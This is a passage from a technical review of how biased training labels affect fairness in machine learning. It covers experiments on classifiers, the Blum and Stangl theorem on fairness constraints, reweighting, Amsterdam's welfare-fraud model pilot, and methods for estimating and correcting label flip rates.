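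Separability also depends partly on the labels. Jones and colleagues froze their trained disease classifiers and retrained only the last layer to see whether it could predict the patient's group. Classifiers trained on biased labels held more information about the group when the images contained more of it, but those trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. This makes sense because the group helps to predict a label only if the label depends on it.

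Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found a similar effect in networks that outline objects in images. As they raised the share of women's faces with shrunken training outlines from zero to 100%, the distance between the average man and the average woman in the network's internal features grew from 7.5 to 19.0. They also found that a widening performance gap can appear to narrow when it is measured against biased labels. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women narrowed from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the biased outlines, but widened from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct ones.

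### Applications to a master's programme

An application with no gender field can still contain a lot of information about the applicant's gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth, then raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's by a random amount with the same average. They varied b from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, a man's recorded score was on average five points higher than that of a woman with the same original score.

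They turned the résumés, essays, reference letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. A simple linear model then learned to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 of these numbers per applicant, without gender as an input.

To measure the model's bias, they had a language model write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and similar details. The bias is the average amount by which the male version outscores the female one. They prove that

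bias = baseline bias + 2b × (rise in the probability of being male)

The baseline is the bias the model would have had if it had learned from the true scores. The last term is how much more likely the applicant is to be a man, given the embedding, when the male version replaces the female one.

The proof uses the same weighted average as before. If π is the probability that an applicant with given inputs is male, the expected error in the recorded score is bπ − b(1 − π), or b(2π − 1). Switching from the female version to the male one increases π, and the prediction rises by 2b times that increase. The proof assumes that the errors depend only on gender and that the model fits the biased scores perfectly. The formula matched the measured bias almost exactly.

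The embeddings predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6%, and swapping the version of an application changed the predicted probability that the applicant was male by 91.2 percentage points. The model therefore inherited about 91% of the bias in the labels, which at b = 2.5 comes to 4.56 points in favour of men.

The baseline was −0.67, so a model trained on the true scores favoured women slightly. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings left out something relevant to admission and correlated with gender, and that gender served as a stand-in for it. A model with more information about the applicants had almost no such bias. The baseline makes the test hard to interpret when label bias is small, because with b below about 0.37 the model would seem to favour women even though its labels were biased against them.

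Isley and colleagues then admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. As b grew, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, and it was effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because less-qualified men replaced better-qualified women.

This happened even though there was no gender field. Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Isley and colleagues produced neutral versions of the applications, without names, gendered pronouns, titles, family roles or the names of single-sex organisations, but a model could still predict gender from subtler patterns in the text, with an AUC of 81.2%. They prefer to replace the embeddings with scores on criteria chosen by admissions staff.

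A model trained on redacted applications will always pass the swap test, because redaction makes the male and female versions identical and they must get the same score. But the model can still give women lower scores based on whatever made the 81.2% possible, so passing the test is poor evidence that it treats women fairly.

Redaction does seem to help, though, roughly as the weighted average would predict. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tried nine kinds of embedding on 24,000 synthetic job applicants, whose hiring scores were biased by gender. Removing explicit signs of gender from the applicants' biographies cut the accuracy of gender prediction from 97–99.5% to 74.5–80%. They then checked how many of the 100 truly best candidates appeared in each model's top 100:

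| Biographies | Best women found | Best men found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35–47% | 90–98% |
| Explicit signs of gender removed | 61–71% | 78–86% |

The gap narrowed from 49–63 points to 9–21 points. Some of this improvement may come from tuning, because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tuned the two sets of models separately and tuned each model partly to give men and women similar scores.

### Random and concentrated errors in tables of data

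Images and essays contain many clues about a person's group, but many real decisions use tables of data. Jackson and colleagues corrupted the labels in 15 such datasets for their Fault Lines benchmark. The datasets cover subjects from home loans to sepsis and have between about 2,000 and 4 million rows each. For random noise, they flipped up to 50% of all labels. For biased noise, they chose one subgroup, such as poor people or members of a racial minority, and applied a noise rate of 30% within it, mostly in one direction. In the hypertension data, for example, they relabelled only poor people who had hypertension. Because the subgroups were fairly small, this changed only 6–10% of each dataset's labels.

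The robust tree-based model mentioned earlier averaged 85.4% accuracy with no added errors and 84.3% with 30–40% of labels flipped at random. A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model, fell from 83.4% to 78.1%. Ranking quality fell more than accuracy. The AUC of CatBoost, a popular boosting program, dropped from 84.0% to 78.8%.

Even random noise sometimes widened the gaps between groups. In data about American colleges, 30% random noise nearly doubled one model's departure from equalized odds between veterans and non-veterans, from 0.065 to 0.124. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in base rates, because the same flip rate can do more damage where one class is rare.

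Biased noise did more harm than the same number of random errors, and it consistently made the models less fair. The gap in recall between groups widened by about 22 percentage points on average, and the gap in approval rates widened by 14 points in the worst-affected models.

The subgroups were defined by features in the data, so models that had those features could presumably identify the subgroup perfectly. The harm should then mostly stay inside the subgroup and be hard to see in overall figures. This happened in the unemployment data mentioned earlier, and in the data on income and on public health insurance, where fairness got much worse but AUC barely changed. In the hospital mortality data, however, AUC fell sharply and the fairness gaps stayed fairly stable, so the models' ability to identify the subgroup can't be the whole explanation.

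The size of the affected group also mattered. When Jackson and colleagues corrupted only the labels of people with both of two disadvantages, 6.5% of rows in the college data, overall performance barely changed. But raising the noise rate in that group from 10% to 40% more than tripled the departure from equalized odds. When they corrupted the labels of everyone with either of two characteristics, 69% of the income data, accuracy fell by about 4% across models.

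Label errors in one group also harmed another. Jackson and colleagues made label noise increase with age in hospital readmission data, yet departures from equalized odds were larger for patients aged 30 to 40 than for older patients. They attribute this to the older patients' inflated labels, which they say distorted the younger patients' false positive rates.

Under biased noise, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, lost a third less AUC than the best boosting program. But it needed careful tuning, and its results varied more between runs.

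### Injected errors and real ones

All of these experiments used either deliberately added errors or synthetic data, which makes it possible to compare a classifier's decisions with the right answers. The size of the harm therefore depends on numbers that the researchers chose. Jackson and colleagues based their choice of subgroups on research into real disparities, but they set the noise rate at 30% to make its effects easy to see. Likewise, nobody has shown that a real admissions office underrates women by anything like 2.5 points.

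The errors were also mostly random within the affected group, while real errors may depend on some other factor. If most of the mistakes come from one careless clinic, whether the harm spreads depends on whether the inputs reveal which clinic a patient attended. If they do, the harm could be confined to that clinic's patients, of every race and sex, even if the model could not predict race or sex.

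Another difficulty is that the labels treated as correct may be wrong. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports from MIMIC, one of the two X-ray datasets that Jones and colleagues used. An automatic labeller had marked all of these reports as showing no finding, but the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of them. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain such errors, but expect them to have a smaller effect than the errors they added. That isn't obvious, because about 31% of the MIMIC images they used are labelled negative, and if 36% of those labels are wrong, then about 11% of all the labels were wrong to begin with. The experiments on MIMIC added errors to between 3.5% and 12% of the labels.

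The radiologist saw only the written reports, not the X-rays, and the sample was deliberately balanced by sex and ethnicity, so the rate for the whole dataset could differ. The labeller also did poorly for every group. If its errors were equally common across groups, comparisons between them might still be roughly right, even though every accuracy figure was wrong.

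## The view that a fairness constraint can undo the bias in the labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under certain conditions, training on biased labels with an equal opportunity constraint, which requires equal recall across groups, produces the same classifier that correct labels would have produced. A lender can use the constraint without knowing how many labels are wrong. The constraint leaves the lender fewer classifiers to choose from, so the best one available makes at least as many errors as before, measured against the lender's records. But if the records are wrong, some of the accuracy the lender gives up came from reproducing their mistakes.

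### The theorem

Blum and Stangl consider a group A, whose data are accurate, and a disadvantaged group B, whose data may be biased in two ways. The records may list a random share e+ of B's true positives as negative. The data may also omit some members of B, and may omit true positives at a different rate from true negatives.

The theorem concerns the best classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors on the true labels. It assumes that this classifier approves the same share of each group and is wrong about the same share, η, of each. It also assumes that the errors are spread evenly, so that if η is 0.2, everyone the classifier approves has an 80% chance of repaying and everyone it refuses has a 20% chance. These assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl admit that this is not always realistic, but point to crimes that different groups commit at similar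 rates despite very different arrest rates. The theorem also assumes that the lender has unlimited data and knows or can infer each person's group.

Let r be group B's share of the population, and let k+ and k- be the shares of B's true positives and true negatives that remain in the data. The theorem has two conditions:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2e+)k+ − ηk-] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k- − η(1 − 2e+)k+] > 0

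If both hold, the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, is the best classifier for the true labels. When nobody is missing, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to

2 × r × e+ × (1 − η) < 1 − 2η

So the constraint works best when group B is small and the true labels are fairly predictable. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the constraint works for any e+ below 100%.

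### How the proof works

Suppose there are 3,000 people in A and 1,000 in B. The best classifier approves half of each group, and 80% of those it approves would repay. The files list 90% of B's good borrowers as defaulters. Of the 500 people in B whom the best classifier approves, 400 would repay, but the files show only 40 repaying. Without a fairness constraint, a classifier trained on these files would refuse everyone in B.

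The best classifier satisfies the constraint. Its true recall is 80% in both groups, and because the label flips are random, its measured recall in B is also 80%.

The constraint rules out refusing only group B, because recall in B would then be zero and the lender would have to refuse everyone in A as well. According to the files, refusing the 500 members of B avoids 460 bad loans and loses 40 good ones, for 420 fewer errors. But refusing the 1,500 members of A whom the best classifier approves avoids 300 bad loans and loses 1,200 good ones, for 900 more errors, so the lender does better to approve both sets of people.

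The rest of the proof deals with less extreme alternatives. A classifier might wrongly refuse some people in a group and wrongly approve others. Blum and Stangl show that correcting both mistakes together, in proportions that keep recall constant, always reduces the errors on the biased data. That leaves only classifiers that are purely too strict or purely too lenient, and equal recall means that they must be so to the same degree in both groups. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with that degree, so the minimum must be at one end of the range, and the only candidates are the best classifier, refusing everybody and approving everybody. The theorem's two conditions rule out the last two.

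### The constraint in the running example

Groups A and B are divided into the usual ten bands. A's labels are correct, and B's have e+ = 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no fairness constraint, the lender approves 50% of A and 30% of B.

Because B's label errors are all downward and occur at a constant rate, measured recall is accurate in both groups. The groups have the same bands, so equal recall means approving the same bands in each. The lender therefore has to make the same decision about A's band and B's band.

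If the groups are the same size, the two bands at 0.55 contain 200 people. The files show 55 of A's and 38.5 of B's repaying. The total of 93.5 is less than half, so the lender refuses both bands. At 0.65, the files show 110.5 out of 200 repaying, so the lender approves both. The lender therefore approves 40% of each group.

If A is three times as large as B, the bands at 0.55 contain 300 people from A and 100 from B. In the files, 203.5 of these 400 people (165 + 38.5) repay, just over half, so the lender approves them and both groups reach the correct rate of 50%.

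| Size of A and B | Rule | Approval rate: A / B | True errors | Errors according to the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | No constraint | 50% / 30% | 540 | 543 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | Equal opportunity | 40% / 40% | 520 | 562 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | No constraint | 50% / 30% | 1,040 | 1,043 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | Equal opportunity | 50% / 50% | 1,000 | 1,075 |

In both cases the constraint reduces the true number of errors, but a lender who checked the files would think the constraint had increased them. With equal groups, though, the constraint only moves 100 loans from A to B. The lender still makes 800 loans instead of 1,000, as it did when its inputs contained no information about group.

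The ten bands do not quite fit Blum and Stangl's assumptions, because some people's outcomes are more predictable than others'. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the theorem still holds in such cases if η is the highest error rate for anyone. Here that is 45%, in the bands at 0.45 and 0.55. The condition becomes 2 × r × 0.3 × 0.55 < 0.1, so B must make up less than about 30% of applicants. The condition is therefore met when B is a quarter of applicants, but not when it is half.

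### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and wrong labels distort those rates. If the lender made the correct decisions in the running example, the measured false positive rate would be 25% in A and 36.5% in B, because B's recorded defaulters include 150 good borrowers. The constraint therefore rules out the correct decisions. To satisfy it while still lending, the lender would have to make worse decisions about A, for instance by choosing some borrowers at random. Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds fails in this way whenever some of B's positives are mislabelled. If the only problem is that people are missing from the data, equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

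Demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group would repay and a perfect classifier exists, but half of group B's good borrowers are missing from the data. The classifier approves half of group A but only a third of the remaining members of B, which violates demographic parity.

Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong seems to be mistaken if wrong labels are the only problem. Changing a label doesn't change who is in the data, so the best classifier still approves the same share of each group. Sharma and Deshpande derive the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. When nobody is missing from the data, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. In the running example, both constraints give 40% approval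 when the groups are the same size and 50% when A is three times as large.

### Where recovery stops

Sharma and Deshpande also show that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient in Blum and Stangl's original setting. Their proof treats the constraint as a change in each group's effective cut-off. The decisions are still correct if nobody's true probability lies between 0.5 and the new cut-off. Blum and Stangl's assumptions guarantee an empty gap around 0.5, because everyone's true probability is either η or 1 − η. In the running example, the gap runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

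Most real populations probably have no such gap, and then recovery is only approximate. With a smooth spread of probabilities instead of bands, the constraint would set the effective cut-off for both groups at 0.5/(1 − 0.3r). When B is a quarter of applicants (r = 0.25), this is 0.54. The lender would then wrongly refuse people in both groups with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.54. But B would still be much better off than without the constraint, when its effective cut-off is 0.714.

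Sharma and Deshpande remove the need for a gap by letting the classifier abstain from uncertain cases, which a person could then decide. For any population, if the best classifier of this kind has equal recall in both groups, the constraint recovers its decisions on the remaining cases under the same conditions as before. They also prove a result for lenders who must choose from a limited family of classifiers, which requires the best classifier in the family to remain the best when the probabilities are slightly distorted. If nobody is missing, it must withstand distortions of at least r × e+, or 7.5% when B is a quarter of applicants and e+ is 0.3.

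Errors can also build up when data pass through several biased processes, a case Sharma and Deshpande also study. If three successive processes each relabel 30% of B's remaining good borrowers as defaulters, the combined e+ is about 66%. In the running example, the constraint would then work only if B made up less than about 14% of applicants.

These results hold only if the best classifier satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, for instance because base rates differ, the constraint can do harm. The theorems also assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with finite data, using equalized odds and removing some of B's positives. Even simple models needed a lot of data to recover from the bias. On smaller datasets with little or moderate bias, the constrained model did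 no better than the unconstrained one.

### Reweighting the records

A lender can give some records more weight than others instead of restricting the classifier. In Blum and Stangl's version, the lender increases the weight of B's recorded positives until they make up the same share of B as of A. In the running example, B has 350 recorded good borrowers and 650 recorded bad ones, so each good record must count as 1.86 records. B's band at 0.55 then has 71.5 weighted good records against 61.5 bad ones, and the lender approves it. In the band at 0.45, bad records still outweigh good ones, so the lender rejects it. B's approval rate returns to 50% whatever the sizes of the groups, and A is unaffected.

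This result is better than the one the constraint produced, but that is partly luck. The correction is exact because half of each group would repay. If only 30% would, the same method would leave group B with an effective cut-off of about 0.55.

Reweighting can also fail completely if there is more than one kind of bias. Blum and Stangl give an example equivalent to this one. Of 1,200 people in B, 300 would repay, and a perfect classifier could identify them. The files list half of these 300 as defaulters, and 600 of the 900 real defaulters are missing. The files therefore show 150 of the remaining 600 people repaying, or 25%, which matches the true repayment rate in A. The lender sees nothing to correct, even though the files make B's good borrowers look only 50% likely to repay. An equal opportunity constraint would still work here.

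Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, offer a more general method. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness requirement, and that a biased labeler tried to be accurate, meaning that the recorded probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones for a given amount of bias. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the requirement is demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group.

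Nobody has to know the factor, because the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all records.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. If a group's rate is too low, raise the weight of its recorded positives and lower the weight of its recorded negatives. If the rate is too high, do the reverse.
4. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat.

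Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right weights on the training examples, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, though for a slightly different mix of people. They think changing only the weights is legally safer, because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

Constant flip rates do not fit their assumption. When e+ is 0.3, the odds for someone with a 95% chance of repaying fall from 19 to about 2, while the odds for someone with a 5% chance fall by less than a third. People missing from the data would change the odds by a constant factor, according to Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) in *How to be fair?* This mismatch may not matter much for yes-or-no decisions, because reweighting a group only moves its effective cut-off. In the running example, if the algorithm adjusts only B's weights, it stops when B's approval rate reaches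 A's 50%. If it adjusts both groups' weights, it can stop with both at 40%.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets with four fairness requirements. It came closest to satisfying the requirement in 15 of the 20 comparisons with an unconstrained classifier and two older methods. Using it to impose equal opportunity on income data raised the error rate only from 14.15% to 14.46%, but using it to impose demographic parity on data about crime in American communities raised the error rate from 11.62% to 30.06%. These error rates were measured against the observed labels, so we can't tell from them whether the method came closer to the true labels.

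Another of their experiments can. They took images of handwritten digits, chose 20% of the training images at random and labelled them all "2". They then tested each classifier against correct labels:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Biased labels, outputs adjusted after training | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, constraint imposed during training | 94.05% |
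| Biased labels, reweighted | 96.16% |

Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but Jiang and Nachum gave the three correction methods the right target, to classify 10% of images as 2s. A lender would rarely know the equivalent figure for its applicants.

### Experiments with two sets of labels

The running example suggests that a constraint can appear to add errors when checked against the files while reducing the true number of errors. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) found this in simulations in *Unlocking Fairness*. They generated data in which two groups had equal base rates, then added label errors biased against one of them. Classifiers trained to approve the groups at similar rates were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary classifier when measured against the biased labels. They were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and their lead grew as the labels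 got worse.

They repeated the experiment with the COMPAS data, treating the recorded rearrests as the truth and adding errors. The results were similar when they sampled the data to equalize base rates. With unequal base rates, the fairness constraint at first reduced accuracy and helped only after they had added enough label errors.

When Wick and colleagues kept the label bias at 20% and removed some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples from the training data, two of the fair classifiers overcorrected and favoured that group. A third avoided this by comparing approval rates on a large unlabelled dataset from which nobody had been removed.

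Favier and colleagues attribute the overcorrection to a change in who is in the data, which label errors alone do not cause. In their simulations, a method that equalises approval rates during training was the most accurate under label bias but performed poorly when people were missing from the data. A standard reweighting method performed poorly in both cases, although in theory it should have worked when people were missing.

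*ABCFair* (2024) also provides some evidence from real data. It compares fairness methods trained on the biased labels of a school performance dataset that also has unbiased labels. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy on the biased labels but higher accuracy on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer with only biased labels could easily choose the wrong method.

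### Reweighting in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation, so a positive result was bad for the applicant. The model learned from past investigations, so its labels may have contained caseworkers' biases, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of what happened.

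The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's main measure of fairness was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones.

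The city then reweighted the training records. Among people whom caseworkers had labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among everyone else. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city said in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

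In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations rose and the success rate hardly changed. The city shelved the pilot in late November 2023.

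The pilot shows that a correction can look successful on one set of applications and fail on the next, but it was not a clean test of the theory because the city was equalising wrongful flags rather than recall and did not know how many of its labels were wrong. The training data were also very unrepresentative. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of the people in them as worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks this may explain why the model flagged too many people overall, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Data protection law prevented it from examining individual records, so it relied on totals that the city calculated.

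## The view that noise should be estimated and corrected

Amsterdam tried to make its model fairer without knowing how many of its labels were wrong. The alternative is to estimate how often each group's labels are wrong, known as the flip rate, and correct for those errors. Correction can work whatever the groups' base rates are, whereas a fairness constraint recovers the right decisions only if those decisions satisfy the constraint. But correction depends on the flip rates, which nobody can read directly from the records.

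### Moving the cut-off

The simplest correction changes each group's cut-off without changing the model. By the earlier formula, someone with a true probability of t gets a score of (1 − e+ − e-)t + e-, so a lender who wants to approve everyone whose true probability is above t can use that score as the group's cut-off.

In the running example, group A's records are correct and group B's have e+ = 0.3, so the cut-off stays at 0.5 for A and drops to 0.35 for B. B's band at 0.55, which scores 0.385, now passes, and its band at 0.45, which scores 0.315, still fails, so B's approval rate returns to 50%.

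The lender has to know e+, and a wrong guess leads to wrong decisions:

| Assumed e+ (really 0.3) | B's cut-off | Approval rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.5 | 30% | 51% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 60% | 84% | 70% |

A rough estimate can be much better than none. Here, any estimate between about 23% and 37% gives the right decisions, because the bands are wide. An estimate that is off by ten points in either direction adds 10 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, while not correcting at all adds 40.

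An average flip rate is less useful when the errors depend on more than the group. The careful and careless firms, for example, misfile 10% and 50% of good borrowers. If the lender uses the 30% average to set B's cut-off at 0.35, recall rises from 32% to 67.5%. But customers of the careful firm then need only a 39% chance of repaying to be approved, while customers of the careless firm need 70%.

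Moving the cut-off also requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision. If the lender can infer group only from address, as in the east–west example, it needs to know how many members of each group live in each half of the city. The right cut-offs are then 0.38 in the east and 0.47 in the west.

An auditor can use the flip rates too. B's files list 35% of people as positive, so the true base rate is (0.35 − e-)/(1 − e+ − e-), or 50%. From this she can calculate a, the share of recorded positives who are truly negative, and b, the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive. Solving the earlier equations for measured recall and measured false positive rate (FPR) then gives

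recall = [(1 − b) × measured recall − a × measured FPR] / (1 − a − b)

FPR = [(1 − a) × measured FPR − b × measured recall] / (1 − a − b)

For the lender who makes no correction, b is about 23% and the measured FPR is 18.7%. The second formula gives the true FPR, 9%.

### Changing the cost of a mistake

A developer can also make the correction during training. Most models learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly their predictions fit the labels. Wang and colleagues, who argue that a fairness constraint on uncorrected labels can do harm, use a replacement that Natarajan and colleagues proposed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Write L(+) for the loss a prediction would incur if the person's label were positive, and L(−) for the loss if it were negative. The surrogate loss is

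for a recorded positive: [(1 − e-)L(+) − e+L(−)] / (1 − e+ − e-)

for a recorded negative: [(1 − e+)L(−) − e-L(+)] / (1 − e+ − e-)

where each person's own group supplies e+ and e-.

A truly positive person is recorded as positive with probability 1 − e+ and as negative with probability e+. Weighting the two lines by these probabilities cancels the L(−) terms and leaves L(+) with a coefficient of (1 − e+)(1 − e-) − e+e-, which equals 1 − e+ − e-. Dividing by the denominator leaves L(+), the loss under a correct label. The same happens for a truly negative person. Minimising the surrogate loss on noisy labels is therefore the same, on average, as minimising the ordinary loss on correct ones.

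Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. With e+ = 0.3, the corrected loss for a recorded good borrower is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, if the lender refuses and about −0.43 if it approves. The losses for recorded bad borrowers don't change. In B's band at 0.55, the files list 38.5 good borrowers and 61.5 bad ones. The total corrected loss is 61.5 − 16.5 = 45 for approving the band and 55 for refusing it. These totals are the numbers of mistakes the lender would really make, so it approves the band.

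If the lender uses the wrong flip rates in the surrogate loss, it makes the same mistakes as it would by moving the cut-off with those rates. Unlike moving the cut-off, the surrogate loss requires people's groups only during training, so the finished classifier can score an applicant without data on her group.

The method is weak when its denominator is small. If e+ and e- add up to 0.9, the formula divides by 0.1, so each record can count several times over, with a positive or negative sign. These large terms cancel out over many records but may not in a small group.

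Wang and colleagues also want equalized odds on the true labels, so they correct the constraint using their formula for true recall, which gave 41% instead of 51% in the running example. The correct decisions have a recall of 75% in both groups, but the formula would put B's recall at about 63%, and the constraint would then push the classifier away from those decisions. The auditor's formulas above avoid this problem and need no extra information, because the flip rates and the records determine the base rate.

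### Peer loss

Peer loss, which Liu and Guo introduced for a single population, needs less information. It is the ordinary loss minus the loss on random mismatches, in which one person's prediction is compared with another person's recorded label. If a classifier ignores its inputs, the two losses cancel on average, so only a classifier whose predictions track the labels can do better.

The correct rule for group B approves the top five bands, but without correction the lender approves only the top three.

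| Per 1,000 people in B | Top five bands | Top three bands |
|---|---|---|
| Errors according to the files | 325 | 293 |
| Errors with mismatched labels | 500 | 440 |
| Difference | −175 | −147 |
| Difference divided by 0.7 | −250 | −210 |

The wrong rule does better when judged on the files alone, but the right one does better under peer loss. The last row is exactly what the lender would have calculated from the true labels.

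Dividing by 0.7, which is 1 − e+ − e-, doesn't change which rule is best for B alone, but it matters when the same classifier also has to serve A. Label errors shrink the differences in loss between rules for B, so without the division, mistakes about B would count for less. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each group's peer loss by its own 1 − e+ − e- and call the result group-weighted peer loss. The lender needs only that number for each group, not the separate rates of upward and downward flips.

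This is exact only when half of each group is truly positive. In a group where 30% would repay, the basic version would approve everyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying, whatever the lender's intended cut-off. Correcting this requires a different weight on the mismatch term, which depends on the true base rate. Wang and colleagues chose the weight by trying values from 0 to 2 on held-out data, and 0.3 worked best on their income dataset. Their fairness constraint for peer loss uses the doubtful formula described earlier.

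### Estimating the flip rates

Wang and colleagues estimate flip rates with confident learning, a method for finding wrong labels by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, which they apply to each group separately:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels and predict each person's probability of being recorded as positive.
2. Average these probabilities over the group's recorded positives. Anyone in the group whose probability is at least this high counts as confidently positive.
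3. Average the predicted probability of a negative label over the group's recorded negatives, and use that average to pick out the confidently negative people.
4. Count how many recorded positives and recorded negatives fall into each confident class, ignoring everyone who is in neither.
5. Scale the counts up so that they add up to the group's actual numbers of recorded positives and recorded negatives.
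6. Treat the confident class as the true label. The estimate of e+ is the share of confident positives whom the files list as negative, and the estimate of e- is the share of confident negatives whom the files list as positive.

With a model that fits the records perfectly, the threshold in group B is a score of about 0.47 for confident positives and about 0.29 for confident negatives. The method counts the top three bands as positive and the bottom four as negative, and ignores the three in between.

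| B's records | Confidently positive | Confidently negative | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive | 178.5 | 56 | 266 and 84 |
| Recorded negative | 121.5 | 344 | 170 and 480 |

The estimates are 39% (170/436) for e+ and 15% (84/564) for e-, while the real rates are 30% and zero. In group A, whose records contain no errors, the method would estimate both rates at 15%.

Confident learning goes wrong because it treats unlikely outcomes as labelling errors. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of repaying a loan, about five will default, and confident learning counts those five as mislabelled. The method works best when the inputs almost determine the true label, which is usually the case when identifying cats in photographs but not when predicting loan repayment.

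The mistakes happen to cancel when the lender wants a true cut-off of 0.5. The estimates then give a cut-off of 0.5 for A and 0.38 for B, and both groups get the right decisions. At the cut-off of 6/7 from the textbook example, the mistakes do not cancel, and the lender would approve people in A with more than a 75% chance of repaying and people in B with more than 78%, when it needs 86% to break even.

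Wang and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated rates have only a limited effect on the surrogate loss, and they argue that enough data will make the errors small. More data would not help in this example, because the model already fits the records perfectly. Zhang and colleagues, who also use confident learning, acknowledge that flip rates cannot, in general, be estimated without further information or assumptions.

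### Experiments on five datasets

Wang and colleagues tested both losses on data about income, rearrest, violent crime, German credit applicants and law students. They flipped training labels at different rates in different groups and left the test labels unchanged. In the income and credit data, they flipped 15% of women's positive labels and 45% of their negative labels, compared with 55% and 35% for men. In the law data, they used the women's rates for white students and the men's rates for Black students. These rates are extreme. For men and Black students, the two rates add up to 90%, and at 100% the flipped labels would contain no information about the true ones.

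Every classifier had to satisfy an equalized odds constraint, to within 2 or 5 percentage points. Each cell below gives the violation, which is the largest difference in recall or false positive rate between groups, followed by accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured both on the original labels and averaged them over five runs.

| Data | Original labels | Wrong labels, no correction | Surrogate loss, known rates | Surrogate loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
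|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 / 83.8% | 8.4 / 76.1% | 1.5 / 81.2% | 1.4 / 76.0% | 1.7 / 75.1% |
| Rearrest, two groups | 2.3 / 65.2% | 3.0 / 60.7% | 0.5 / 61.7% | 0.4 / 62.3% | 1.1 / 65.3% |
| Rearrest, four groups | 5.9 / 66.0% | 12.9 / 53.7% | 0.9 / 65.7% | 2.5 / 58.8% | 1.4 / 57.6% |
| Violent crime, four groups | 0.4 / 60.2% | 7.2 / 52.2% | 4.8 / 53.1% | 7.8 / 55.4% | 0.7 / 52.7% |
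| German credit | 0.7 / 74.5% | 2.7 / 70.5% | 11.8 / 68.5% | 11.1 / 71.5% | 1.6 / 70.5% |
| Law students | 0.6 / 90.7% | 2.7 / 90.2% | 0.4 / 90.3% | 2.0 / 89.9% | 0.6 / 90.3% |

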